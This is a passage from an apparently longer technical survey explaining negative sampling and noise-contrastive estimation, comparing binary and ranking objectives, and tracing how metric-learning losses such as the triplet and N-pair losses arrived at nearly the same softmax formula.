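In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what negative sampling estimates in general. Suppose that the noise follows the unigram distribution and consider one pair (w, c). It occurs among the data with probability p(w, c) and is expected K p(w)p(c) times as noise per data pair. Its share of the objective is therefore

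p(w, c) ln σ(s) + K p(w)p(c) ln σ(−s).

The derivative with respect to s is p(w, c) σ(−s) − K p(w)p(c) σ(s). Setting it to zero and using σ(s)/σ(−s) = e^s gives

s = ln [p(w, c) / (p(w)p(c))] − ln K.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of w and c, the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would if independent. Linguists had used PMI to measure word association since 1990. In the example, the word is ten times as common in the context as overall, so the PMI is ln 10 = 2.30. Subtracting ln 5 = 1.61 gives 0.69, as before.

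If we arrange the scores in a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, word2vec approximates this table as the product of two much smaller ones containing the vectors, a technique known as matrix factorisation. Levy and Goldberg gave the corresponding table for noise-contrastive estimation as ln p(w|c) − ln K. In Mnih and Teh's version, the classifier's correction already includes K, so the −ln K term disappears.

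The result rests on two main assumptions. The first is that noise words are drawn from the unigram distribution p(w). Word2vec normally raises the unigram probabilities to the power of 3/4, which replaces p(w) with p_n(w) in the score, so the score is no longer exactly a shifted PMI. The second is that the vectors are long enough for every score to take its best value independently of the others. Levy and Goldberg's experiments had 189,533 words and as many contexts, or about 36 billion scores, but vectors of 500 numbers provide only about 190 million parameters to produce them. In addition, the PMI of a pair that never occurs together is minus infinity, which no finite vectors can match.

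Levy and Goldberg measured how far word2vec fell short of the best possible value of its objective. With K = 5, the gap was 39% for vectors of 100 numbers and 7% for vectors of 1,000. A table of PMI − ln K, with negative entries set to zero, came within 0.0001% of the best value. Despite this, the table did worse on grammar analogies, answering 46.6% correctly, against 61.9% for word2vec with 1,000 numbers per vector. It did better on a mixed set of analogies, with 64.4% to word2vec's 61.6%.

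The formula identifies the target, but how useful the vectors are also depends on how they approximate it. Melamud, Dagan and Goldberger (2016), in *PMI Matrix Approximations with Applications to Neural Language Modeling*, proved that the shortfall in the objective equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal classifier's label probabilities and the actual ones. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) explicitly weights each pair in this average in proportion to how often it occurs in the data and noise combined. Word2vec therefore tolerates larger errors on rare pairs. Levy and Goldberg suspected that this explains its advantage on grammar, where common words such as "the" and "had" provide much of the evidence.

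The PMI account is still a good approximation for many purposes, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) relies on a simplified version of word2vec whose target is close to the PMI table. But the account is not an exact formula for trained scores. In a small test with vectors of 100 numbers, Fan (2026) found in *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings* that scores rose by only about 0.7 for each unit of PMI.

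### Can negative sampling estimate a language model?

Dyer concluded that applying the softmax to scores trained with negative sampling generally gives the wrong probabilities, as the example of the common word shows. The exception is uniform noise with K equal to the size of the vocabulary, because K p_n(w) is then 1 for every word. Dyer argued that negative sampling otherwise lacks the consistency of noise-contrastive estimation, and that researchers should use it only to learn word representations.

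Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, read the same objective differently. They treated the product of the two vectors as the logarithm of a ratio to the noise, which gives the model

p(w|c) = p_n(w) exp(s(w, c)) / Z(c), where Z(c) = Σ p_n(w′) exp(s(w′, c)).

Substituting this model into the ordinary noise-contrastive classifier cancels p_n(w), leaving the negative-sampling formula. Word2vec is therefore a consistent estimator of this model if the model is correct and Z(c) is the same for every context. The training objective omits the noise probabilities, but one can multiply by them afterwards. In the example, K p_n(w) exp(s) = 5 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.01, which is the true probability.

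Dyer is right, and so are Ma and Collins, because they are discussing different models. Negative sampling does not estimate Dyer's model, in which probabilities are proportional to exp(s), but under the stated condition it does estimate Ma and Collins's, in which they are proportional to p_n(w) exp(s). Dyer's general verdict is still too strong, because correcting for the noise distribution requires only knowing that distribution, and the user chose it. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), for example, makes this correction when it interprets vectors for scientific papers trained with negative sampling.

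Experiments support the correction. In their 2016 paper, Melamud, Dagan and Goldberger set out to refute Dyer's claim. They trained recurrent language models by negative sampling with unigram noise, multiplied exp(s) by p(w) at test time, and normalised the result. Perplexity was poor without the multiplication, but with it Melamud and colleagues reported in 2017 a perplexity of 98.4 on the Penn Treebank, compared with 104.3 for noise-contrastive estimation. On a benchmark of about 0.8 billion words, negative sampling reached 65.8, compared with 69.3. They described the methods as comparable and suggested that negative sampling might be easier to train because its log-odds do not have to offset large differences in word frequency.

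The condition on Z(c) is harder to satisfy. Word2vec has no separate parameter for the constant. As *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out, its log-odds are just the product of the vectors, with no bias term. For the probabilities K p_n(w) exp(s) to sum to one, Z(c) must therefore equal 1/K in every context. Vectors that reproduced all the true ratios would meet this requirement, but vectors of a few hundred numbers can generally meet it only approximately, and the binary objective is then not guaranteed to be consistent. Ma and Collins proved that a ranking objective, in which the model picks the real word from several candidates, allows Z(c) to vary freely.

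## Is it better to judge each sample or to pick the true one from a set?

Under the binary objective, a classifier labels each word separately as data or noise. Under the ranking objective, it receives one observed word mixed with K noise words, all for the same context, and has to pick out the observed one. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) trained language models with the ranking objective on a vocabulary of 793,471 words, which made the full softmax very slow. The better choice depends mainly on whether the model can keep its partition function nearly the same in every context, and on whether the user needs that function after training.

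### One observed word among K + 1 candidates

Suppose we shuffle one observed word, drawn from p(w|c), with K noise words, drawn from p_n, and label the resulting list w₀, …, w_K. If w_k is the observed word, the probability of the list is p(w_k|c) times the noise probabilities of the other words. Dividing this by the product of all K + 1 noise probabilities, which is the same whichever word was observed, leaves the density ratio p(w_k|c)/p_n(w_k). Because the shuffle makes the observed word equally likely to be in any position, Bayes' rule gives the probability that w_k is the observed word as its density ratio divided by the sum of all the words' ratios.

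In the earlier example, one word had a probability of 0.01 in the context and 0.001 in the noise, and a common word had a probability of 0.05 in both. Their ratios of context to noise probability are 10 and 1. If these are the only two candidates, the rarer word is the observed one with probability 10/11. The common word is five times as probable in this context, but it is also much more likely to be drawn as noise.

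To recover p(w|c) from such comparisons, Jozefowicz and colleagues subtracted the log noise probability from each score. Write t(w, c) = s(w, c) − ln p_n(w) for the corrected score. For one observed word, the two objectives to maximise are:

- binary: ln σ(t(w₀, c) − γ − ln K) + Σ ln σ(−t(w_k, c) + γ + ln K), summed over the K noise words
- ranking: t(w₀, c) − ln Σ exp(t(w_k, c)), summed over all K + 1 candidates

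Here γ is a free parameter that replaces ln Z. The ranking objective has no such parameter, because adding the same number to every candidate's score doesn't change the objective. Without the correction, the scores would estimate log density ratios, as they do in word2vec. The N-pair loss, which appeared in metric learning in the same year, has nearly the same form but no correction.

The two objectives also update the scores differently. Let q_k be the probability that the model gives to candidate k, where candidate 0 is the observed word. A ranking update raises the observed word's score with weight 1 − q₀ and lowers each noise word's score with weight q_k, so the total increase equals the total decrease. In a binary update, each weight depends only on that word's own score. Binary training can therefore correct an error that makes all the scores in a context too high by the same amount,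 but ranking training cannot.

Jozefowicz and colleagues thought that tying the updates together might make ranking the better choice. They tested both objectives on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a collection of about 0.8 billion words, with the same recurrent network. The test perplexities were:

| Passes through the data | Training time (hours) | Binary | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 97 | 60 |
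| 5 | 4 | 58 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 53 | 45 |
| 20 | 14 | 49 | 44 |
| 50 | 34 | 46.1 | 43.7 |

Ranking's advantage was mostly that it learned faster, since its lead shrank from 37 points after one pass to 2.4 after 50. Jozefowicz and colleagues saved computation in training by drawing 8,192 noise words per step and sharing them among 2,560 positions in the text, which took about a hundredth as many multiplications as a full softmax. At test time they still had to sum over the whole vocabulary.

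### Where the binary objective goes wrong

Ma and Collins asked whether each objective finds the right conditional probabilities given unlimited data. For both, they assumed that the model family contains the true distribution. The binary objective also requires the normalizer Z(c) to be the same for every context at the true parameters.

This condition is demanding because each context contributes one equation, and a model with d parameters has only d + 1 numbers, including γ, to satisfy them all. In a language model, the number of equations grows exponentially with the length of the context. Equivalently, the score must be flexible enough to absorb ln Z(c). A score from a restricted family may not be, but a completely unrestricted score always is. As Ou points out, the result therefore agrees with the theorem for unrestricted models, whose optimum equals the true distribution and so is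 already normalised.

Ma and Collins built a small example with two equally common contexts and two labels. In context 1, label 1 has the score ln θ₁ and label 2 has the score ln θ₂. In context 2, both labels have the score ln θ₂. The true parameters are θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 3, so the partition functions are 1 + 3 = 4 and 3 + 3 = 6. The odds of label 1 against label 2 are 1 to 3 in context 1 and even in context 2.

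Suppose the noise picks each label half the time. The binary classifier has to use one value, θ₂e^(−γ), for three combinations of context and label, whose true conditional probabilities are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5. Since the three combinations are equally common in the noise, the best single value is their average, 7/12. The remaining combination has its own parameter, so θ₁e^(−γ) takes the correct value of 1/4. The estimated odds of label 1 in context 1 are therefore 1/4 to 7/12, or 3 to 7, which gives it a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.25. The result doesn't depend on K, so neither more data nor more noise can correct the error.

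With ranking and K = 1, the observed label and the noise label are the same half the time, and those pairs carry no information. When they differ in context 1, label 1 is the observed one with probability 0.25, and the model gives this a probability of θ₁/(θ₁ + θ₂). Setting these probabilities equal gives the correct odds of 1 to 3. In context 2, the labels have equal scores whatever θ₂ is, so that context does not affect the estimate.

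Giving each context its own constant would also repair the binary objective. Mnih and Teh originally planned to do this, but found that fixing every normaliser at one worked just as well. Ma and Collins tested how the extra constants affected accuracy, using simulated data with 100 labels, 16,000 observations and K = 32. As they raised the number of contexts from 100 to 400, the binary estimates became less accurate, because the same data had to determine more constants. The accuracy of ranking and maximum likelihood did not depend on the number of contexts. Without the constants, the binary estimates were much worse, and their divergence from the true distribution rose from 0.19 to 0.26.

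### Why ranking finds the right probabilities

Ma and Collins proved that the ranking objective is consistent for any fixed K of at least 1, even if Z(c) varies. The argument runs as follows:

1. For a given context and list of candidates, let β_k be the true probability that candidate k is the observed one, and q_k the model's probability. With unlimited data, the objective is an average of Σ β_k ln q_k over all contexts and lists. Each of these sums is largest when q_k = β_k for every candidate.
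2. At the true parameters, exp(s(w, c)) = p(w|c)Z(c). The factor Z(c) appears in the numerator of q_k and in every term of its denominator, so it cancels. The model then has q_k = β_k on every list at once, and the true parameters maximise the objective.
3. Every list has a positive probability of occurring, so any other maximiser must also match β_k on every list. Consider a list with the word w in one position and another word w′ in the other K. The model's probability for w is 1/(1 + K exp(t(w′, c) − t(w, c))), which fixes the difference between the two scores.
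4. Any two maximisers can therefore differ only by a constant within each context. The softmax removes that constant, so both give the same conditional probabilities.

Ma and Collins extend this from unlimited data to growing samples by assuming that the scores vary continuously with the parameters and that the parameters lie in a bounded range. They also assume that the sets of contexts and labels are finite and that the noise can produce every label. *Revisiting Energy Based Models as Policies* (2023) formulates the ranking objective for continuous outputs, such as a robot's movements. The noise there may depend on the context and come from a trained model, such as a normalising flow, and the partition function cancels in the same way.

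Jozefowicz and colleagues called the ranking objective importance sampling, after Bengio and Senécal's earlier algorithm for language models. Ma and Collins object that the earlier algorithm has a similar but different objective. Bengio and Senécal's algorithm approximates the gradient of the log-likelihood with a bias that vanishes only as K, the number of noise words per observation, grows, whereas ranking converges to the right answer even when K is 1.

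The name "conditional noise-contrastive estimation" is more confusing because it has two meanings. Ou uses it for fitting conditional models such as p(w|c). Ceylan and Gutmann use it for their method with displaced copies of the data, which amounts to ranking two candidates.

### How much noise each objective needs

As K grows, both estimators approach the accuracy of maximum likelihood. Ma and Collins proved that the gap in large-sample mean squared error is at most a constant divided by K for the binary objective and at most a constant divided by √K for ranking. Both results require bounded scores and gradients and a large enough K. The binary rate also requires the partition function to be the same in every context.

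These rates seem to favour the binary objective, but they are upper limits, and the limit for ranking may be loose. Take the earlier example of a single distribution with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 and uniform noise. For T observations, the variances of the estimate of ln *a* are:

| | K = 1 | K = 10 | Unlimited noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 9.33/T | 5.73/T | 5.33/T |
| Ranking | 10.67/T | 5.75/T | 5.33/T |

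Ranking is less accurate at K = 1 because half of its comparisons are between identical values. By K = 10 the difference has almost disappeared, and ranking's excess error over maximum likelihood has fallen by a factor of about 13, a rate faster than 1/√K and close to 1/K. In Ma and Collins's simulations, a very small K was enough for ranking when the sample was large.

### Results on the Penn Treebank

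The theory favours ranking whenever the partition function varies, yet the binary objective did better in Ma and Collins's first language-modelling experiment. They trained two-layer recurrent networks with 200, 650 and 1,500 units per layer on the Penn Treebank, using unigram noise. They then repeated the experiment with the kind of penalty on (ln Z(c))² that Goldberger and Melamud added to the softmax objective, here estimated from sampled words. The test perplexities, with K = 1,600 for both contrastive objectives, were:

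| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 111.5 | 82.7 | 78.4 |
| Ranking | 110.6 | 81.7 | 77.5 |
| Binary | 104.8 | 81.5 | 75.9 |
| Maximum likelihood with penalty | 105.4 | 79.9 | 77.0 |
| Ranking with penalty | 105.4 | 79.8 | 75.0 |
| Binary with penalty | 104.8 | 82.5 | 75.7 |

Ma and Collins normalised the probabilities before computing perplexity, so the binary objective's lead did not come from unnormalised outputs. They suggest that these networks are flexible enough to absorb most of ln Z(c), which would make the binary objective's extra condition nearly true. But flexibility cannot be the whole explanation, because the binary objective had its largest lead with the smallest network. This pattern fits better with Goldberger and Melamud's finding that smaller networks trained with the binary objective stay closer to normalised.

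The penalty improved the small model's perplexity by about 5 points under the ranking objective and 6 under maximum likelihood, but had no effect under the binary objective. Much of the binary objective's advantage therefore probably came from keeping the partition functions steady, which discourages overfitting. The other objectives can get the same benefit from the penalty.

Ma and Collins conclude that ranking outperforms the binary objective once the penalty is added. Their results support this for the medium model (79.8 against 82.5) and the large one (75.0 against 75.7), but not for the small one (105.4 against 104.8). At each size, the same objective does better on the validation data. They report one figure per setting, so differences of less than a point could be due to chance.

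In the two experiments on real text, when there was no penalty, the binary objective did better on the Penn Treebank but the ranking objective did better on the One Billion Word Benchmark. The size of the data may explain this. Jozefowicz and colleagues regard overfitting as the main problem on the Penn Treebank but not on larger datasets, so an objective that restrains the model would help more on the small dataset. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments also differ in vocabulary, network and noise sampling.

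### What the ranking objective gives up

The cancellation that makes ranking consistent also discards information. If s(w, c) maximises the objective, so does s(w, c) + b(c) for any function b of the context, provided the model can represent the shifted score. The data therefore determine the differences between scores within a context, but not a constant added to all of them.

For a single distribution, ranking estimates only the shape of the density, while the binary objective also estimates its scale. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* draws the same contrast. After training by ranking, a user can still estimate the normalizing constant Z from the noise sample, but this takes an extra step of importance sampling or bridge sampling.

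For a conditional model, the user would have to repeat that step in every context. A language model trained by ranking must sum over the whole vocabulary to give the probability of even one word. A model trained with the binary objective can often skip the sum, as Baltescu and Blunsom did to speed up translation. The normaliser is needed to compare one word's scores in two contexts or to read a score as a pointwise mutual information, but not to rank the words within one context, because b(c) is the same for all of them.

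### How researchers choose now

Recommendation models have to rank thousands of products or films for each user. *Is Softmax Loss all you need?* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) compares many alternatives to the full softmax, using three kinds of recommendation model and three public datasets. The alternatives include the binary form of noise-contrastive estimation and sampled softmax, which is essentially the ranking objective. Sampled softmax was consistently more stable in training than the binary form. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the bias of sampled softmax shrinking as K grows, whereas they describe the binary objective's bias as irreducible.

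"Bias" here means the gap between the value of a loss and the value of the full softmax loss, not an error in the estimated parameters. The binary objective is a different function from the log-likelihood, so its value need not approach that of the softmax loss even when both have the same best parameters. Pu and colleagues list the binary objective as consistent in the limit of many negatives. Their experiments are a good reason to try ranking first in recommendation, but their bias formula does not show that the binary objective converges to the wrong model.

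Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to earn rewards by trial and error, have chosen ranking for the reason Ma and Collins gave. They model the next state of the environment given the current state and action, and the partition function differs for every such pair. In *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2022) use ranking because, they say, the binary objective cannot be consistent for a conditional model. This claim is too strong, since the binary objective is consistent when the model is self-normalised.

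Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) extend this approach in *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their model multiplies the noise density by the exponential of a product of two vectors, one for the current state and action and one for the next state. The noise density then cancels from the ranking objective, so they need no formula for it. They want to use the first vector to predict future rewards, but the exact expression for those rewards contains the partition function, which ranking discards. They add a layer to the reward-predicting network to compensate for the missing function.

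Noise that is too easy to recognise is still a problem with ranking. To make the candidates harder to tell apart, Gao and colleagues add random disturbances of several sizes to both the true next state and the negatives, and average the ranking objective over the sizes. Large disturbances make the two distributions overlap more. The vector for the current state and action is the same at every size, so it has to be useful for both hard and easy comparisons.

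The binary form is still used when scores from different contexts must be compared. In *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model on random walks through mazes to estimate how likely a walk from one place is to be at another after a given number of steps. The starting place is the context. Positives are pairs of observations from the same walk, and negatives pair a starting place with an independently drawn destination. For each number of steps, the model learns one offset, shared by all starting places, in place of −ln Z.

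The program plans a route by predicting where each possible move would lead and comparing the scores of those places for the same goal, so each move is a different context. If Kong and colleagues had trained the model to rank destinations for each starting place, each move's score could have contained a different arbitrary constant, and comparing the scores would have had no clear meaning. The binary objective at least pushes the scores towards a common scale.

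When Z varies with the starting place, a single offset cannot correct the estimated density ratios exactly, as Kong and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that two moves have estimated ratios of 2.0 and 1.8 for the goal. Correct ratios average 1 over destinations drawn from the noise. If the first move's ratios average 1.25 and the second's average 1, the first move's corrected ratio is 2.0/1.25 = 1.6, so the second move is better. The planner uses the uncorrected scores, yet it reached 97% of randomly chosen goals in a large maze and 85% in a giant one when it always followed the single most promising time scale. Ranking several starting places for one goal would also solve the problem, because the unknown constant would then depend only on the goal and could not change the order of the moves.

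## How did metric learning arrive at nearly the same formula?

Jozefowicz and colleagues used the ranking objective to train a language model, so they needed its scores to yield correct probabilities. In the same year, Kihyuk Sohn's *Improved Deep Metric Learning with Multi-class N-pair Loss Objective* (2016) used almost the same formula to compare photographs. Metric learning trains an encoder to give similar inputs nearby vectors and dissimilar inputs distant ones. This does not require a probability distribution, and researchers in the field built their losses from distances.

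A typical use of metric learning is face verification, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. An ordinary classifier needs a fixed set of categories and many examples of each. A verification system has to work on people who were not in its training data, and it may have only a few photographs of each. *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification* (Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun, 2005) therefore proposed learning a distance that can be computed between any two photographs.

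### Comparing pairs

Chopra and colleagues ran both photographs through the same network and measured the distance between the two output vectors. A year later, Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, used a simple loss for such pairs. If D is the distance between the two vectors, the loss is

- ½D² for a similar pair
- ½ max(0, m − D)² for a dissimilar pair

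where m is a fixed margin. With m = 1, a dissimilar pair at distance 0.4 has a loss of 0.18, and one at distance 1 or more has none. Hadsell and colleagues compared the two terms to springs, one that always pulls similar points together and one that pushes dissimilar points apart until they are m away from each other.

Without the second term, the encoder could make the loss zero by giving every input the same vector. Similarly, maximum likelihood without the partition function makes the fitted bell curve flat. Chopra and colleagues pointed out that a normalised probability model cannot collapse this way, but they still preferred an unnormalised one. Metric learning thus avoided the partition function, which noise-contrastive estimation was later designed to estimate.

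The choice of similar pairs determines which differences the encoder learns to ignore. Hadsell and colleagues trained an encoder on images of handwritten 4s and 9s, some of them shifted sideways by up to six pixels. When they labelled only the images with the closest pixel values as similar, the vectors formed five clusters, one for each amount of shift. When they also labelled shifted copies as similar, the clusters disappeared and each image landed close to its shifted copies.

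### A softmax over neighbours

Metric learning already had a softmax by then. Goldberger, Roweis and colleagues (2004), in *Neighbourhood Components Analysis*, wanted a better distance for nearest-neighbour classification, which labels a new point by looking at the closest labelled examples. The nearest neighbour can change abruptly when the distance changes slightly, which makes the number of errors hard to minimise. They therefore let each point i choose a neighbour j at random, with probability

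p_ij = exp(−D_ij²) / Σ exp(−D_ik²), summed over all points k other than i.

Here D_ij is the distance between the two points after a learned linear transformation. One version of the objective maximises the expected number of points that choose a neighbour of their own class. Another maximises the sum of the log probabilities that each point does so. If a point has only one other point in its class, its term in the second version is the logarithm of a softmax over one positive and several negatives, with −D² as the score. Both versions were published six years before the paper that named noise-contrastive estimation.

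Goldberger and colleagues also trained a neural network on pairs of faces of different people with nearly the same rotation and size. They used a softmax over pairs to bring the two vectors in each pair together. The network learned to represent rotation and size as polar coordinates on a plane. The University of Toronto's web page *Dimensionality Reduction @ Toronto* describes neighbourhood components analysis as very similar to stochastic neighbour embedding, which also turns distances into normalised similarities.

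### Comparing triplets

The pairwise loss needs a fixed standard of similarity. *Deep metric learning using Triplet network* (2014) objects that similarity depends on context, since two people look alike in a collection of random objects but not necessarily in a collection of portraits. The triplet loss makes a relative comparison instead. It takes a query x, a positive x⁺ of the same class and a negative x⁻ of another class:

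max(0, D(x, x⁺)² − D(x, x⁻)² + m).

The loss is zero once the negative's squared distance from the query exceeds the positive's by at least m. Photographs of the same person can therefore be some distance apart, as long as photographs of other people are farther away.

*FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) used this loss to train an encoder that mapped each face to a unit-length vector of 128 numbers. It reached 99.63% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test of face verification. The result depended on careful selection of triplets. Most possible triplets already satisfied the constraint, so they took up computing time without improving the network. Always choosing the hardest negative could make all the vectors collapse to a single point. *FaceNet* therefore used "semi-hard" negatives, which were farther from the query than the positive was, but not by the full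 margin. Finding enough of these negatives required batches of about 1,800 faces.

### One negative at a time

Sohn objected that the pairwise and triplet losses use only one negative per update. An update that moves a query away from one class may move it closer to another, so training is unstable. Training also becomes slow, because once an encoder separates a query from 99% of the other classes, only one random triplet in a hundred still changes the network. With 71 random negatives from different classes, there is about an even chance that at least one is still hard to tell apart from the positive.

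Song, Xiang and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Metric Learning via Lifted Structured Feature Embedding*, had already tried to get more comparisons out of each batch. Six images form three separate pairs or two separate triplets, but there are 15 ways to pair them up. Running an image through the network is expensive, while comparing two finished vectors is cheap. For each positive pair (i, j), the lifted structured loss therefore uses all the negatives of both images in the batch:

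J_ij = D_ij + ln [Σ exp(m − D_ik) + Σ exp(m − D_jl)],

where k runs over the negatives of i, and l over the negatives of j. The loss for the batch is half the average of max(0, J_ij)² over the positive pairs. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth substitute for the maximum, so the closest negatives count most. Song and colleagues had found that using only the hardest negative led to a bad local optimum.

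We can also write J_ij as −ln [exp(−D_ij) / Σ exp(m − D)], with the sum over all those negatives. This is the negative logarithm of a softmax, except that the positive is missing from the denominator.

### The N-pair loss

Sohn put the positive into the denominator and used inner products as scores. (For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the inner product, so a large inner product means a small distance.) The loss takes a query, one positive and N − 1 negatives, which makes N + 1 examples, so Sohn called it the (N+1)-tuplet loss. If f, f⁺ and f_i are their vectors, it is

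ln [1 + Σ exp(f·f_i − f·f⁺)] = −ln [exp(f·f⁺) / (exp(f·f⁺) + Σ exp(f·f_i))].

Suppose the positive has a score of 2 and two negatives have scores of 1 and 0. The softmax gives the positive a probability of 0.67, so the loss is 0.41. The next update raises the positive's score with weight 0.33 and lowers the negatives' scores with weights 0.24 and 0.09, so the harder negative automatically has more influence.

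With N = 2 there is one negative, and the loss is ln [1 + exp(f·f⁻ − f·f⁺)]. This is a smooth version of the triplet loss without a margin, max(0, f·f⁻ − f·f⁺). Sohn states that, under mild assumptions, an encoder minimises one exactly when it minimises the other. This claim seems too strong, because the triplet loss is zero for any encoder that always scores the positive higher than the negative, while the smooth version keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens.

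To justify using more negatives, Sohn considered an ideal loss with one example from every other class. That loss has the form of an ordinary softmax classifier, whose denominator Sohn called a partition function. A tuplet with more negatives approximates this denominator better.

More negatives would normally require much more computation. N separate tuplets contain (N + 1)N images, which is 5,256 for N = 72. Sohn instead drew two images from each of N classes. The first image of each pair serves as a query and the second as its positive, and the second images of the other pairs serve as its negatives. The batch then has only 2N images, or 144 for N = 72, and its loss is

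(1/N) Σ_i ln [1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(f_i·f_j⁺ − f_i·f_i⁺)].

Sohn called this combination of loss and batch the multi-class N-pair loss.

When there are thousands of classes, a random batch may contain few that are easily confused. Sohn suggested choosing hard classes instead of hard images:

1. Draw a large number of classes at random and run one or two images from each through the network.
2. Start with one of these classes, and repeatedly add the class that most violates the triplet constraint relative to those already chosen, until there are N.
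3. Draw two images from each chosen class.

An inner product also grows with the lengths of the vectors, although only their directions should matter. Fixing all lengths at 1 would keep every score between −1 and 1, which Sohn considered too restrictive. Even if the positive scored 1 and all 71 negatives scored −1, the softmax would give the positive a probability of only 9%. Sohn instead penalized the squared length of the vectors. Many later losses fix the lengths at 1 but divide the scores by a small constant, the temperature, which widens their range.

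### Sohn's experiments

Sohn compared four losses in most experiments, using batches of the same size for each. The first was the smooth triplet loss, and the second was the same loss with hard classes. The third, called one-vs-one, used the N-pair batch but compared the positive with each negative separately, adding up the resulting losses. The fourth was the multi-class N-pair loss. The N-pair losses used randomly chosen classes. The results, in per cent, were:

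| Test | Triplet | Triplet, hard classes | One-vs-one | N-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-333: recognition | 70.2 | 83.2 | 86.8 | 88.4 |
| Car-333: verification | 49.0 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 76.0 |
| Flower-610: recognition | 71.6 | 82.9 | 84.1 | 85.6 |
| Flower-610: verification | 73.0 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 88.6 |
| Online Products: retrieval | 53.3 | 62.4 | 60.7 | 65.3 |
| Car-196: retrieval | 53.8 | 61.6 | 69.5 | 71.1 |
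| CUB-200 birds: retrieval | 43.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Faces: verification | 95.9 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 98.3 |
| Faces: identification | 55.1 | 60.9 | 66.2 | 88.6 |

Car-333 and Flower-610 contain 333 car models and 610 kinds of flower, with the same classes in training and testing. Verification on these two sets required the positive to be closer to the query than any of 71 negatives. In the retrieval tests, none of the classes had appeared in training, and the figure is how often the nearest image belonged to the right class. The face encoders were trained on 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people, and in the identification test they had to find the right person in a gallery.

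An ordinary softmax classifier did slightly better than the N-pair loss at recognising cars (89.2%) but much worse at verification (55.4%). Sohn's explanation was that a classifier can correctly label an image close to the boundary with another class, but verification is likely to fail there. Choosing hard classes raised the N-pair result on Online Products from 65.3% to 67.7%, compared with 61.8% for the lifted structured loss.

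Sohn also varied the number of classes in a batch of 384 face images. Identification accuracy was 88.6% with two images from each of 192 people and 79.6% with twelve images from each of 32 people. For batches with more than two images per class, Sohn used the formula from neighbourhood components analysis, since the N-pair loss allows only one positive per query.

### What the reviewers questioned

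NIPS accepted the paper and published six reviews of the submitted version (NIPS reviews, 2016). Several reviewers asked what was new compared with neighbourhood components analysis, which already used many negatives. One of them considered the batch construction the main contribution.

The results largely support that reviewer. The one-vs-one loss uses the same batches as the N-pair loss, so the difference between those two columns shows the effect of the joint softmax. For cars, flowers and birds, this difference is at most about 3 points, while moving from the plain triplet loss to one-vs-one adds between 5 and 24 points. For face identification, however, the joint softmax adds 22 points.

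Another reviewer argued that Sohn had compared the loss with weak competitors. Sohn had not tested a triplet method that also avoids wasted updates, by searching through the negatives until it finds one that violates the constraint. *Improved Deep Metric Learning* does include triplets with hard classes, but that is a different procedure. *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning* (2017) later reported that a simple pairwise loss is sufficient if the examples are chosen the right way. So part of the N-pair loss's advantage may come from better negatives, which other losses could use too.

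Reviewers also asked whether the triplet networks had finished training, and why training stopped after the same 20,000 updates for every loss in the retrieval tests. For faces, the published paper includes training curves over 240,000 updates, and the N-pair network needed only 15,000 to reach the loss at which the triplet network converged. This is good evidence that the N-pair network learned faster on faces, but it does not show whether the triplet networks had finished training in the shorter retrieval runs.

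### Side by side with the ranking objective

With K = N − 1 negatives, both formulas pick one positive from K + 1 candidates. If candidate 0 is the positive and we write both as quantities to maximise, they are:

- ranking: s(w₀, c) − ln p_n(w₀) − ln Σ exp(s(w_k, c) − ln p_n(w_k))
- N-pair: f(x)·f(x₀) − ln Σ exp(f(x)·f(x_k))

In the N-pair loss, the query x corresponds to the context c, and the inner product to the score. The loss has no correction for the noise probabilities. If the noise is uniform, ln p_n is the same for every candidate and cancels, so the two formulas are identical.

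The methods still choose their candidates differently. In a language model, the noise can produce any word, including the one that followed the context. Sohn's method uses images that people have labelled. The positive is another image with the query's label, and the negatives all have different labels from the query.

The ranking objective's scores estimate the logarithm of a density ratio, up to a constant for each context. If a car's model is always recognisable from its photograph, an image of the query's model has zero probability of being a negative, so the ratio is infinite. The ideal softmax probability for the positive is then 1, which no finite scores can produce. The penalty on the vectors' lengths keeps the scores finite, so the size of the scores depends on the strength of that penalty. The consistency proof by Ma and Collins does not cover this case, because it assumes that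 the noise can produce every label. None of this is a defect in Sohn's method, which only has to put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes.

### Descent or convergence?

The N-pair loss came from metric learning, not from noise-contrastive estimation. Sohn's 32 references include neighbourhood components analysis, the triplet loss and the lifted structured loss, but nothing by Gutmann and Hyvärinen, Mnih or Mikolov. Song and colleagues do not cite noise-contrastive estimation either. Sohn may still have read the work on noise-contrastive estimation, but the paper starts from the triplet loss and adds negatives to it, without using a noise distribution. Shim (2022), in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Transformers*, similarly describes Sohn's formula as mathematically consistent with noise-contrastive estimation but rooted in metric learning and directly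 influenced by neighbourhood components analysis.

The two lines of work converged because both used the same model, a softmax over all classes, which took too much computation to use in full during training. Jozefowicz and colleagues had a large vocabulary, and Sohn would have had to run an image from every class through a deep network at each update. Both replaced the full set of classes with a small sample that included the correct one.

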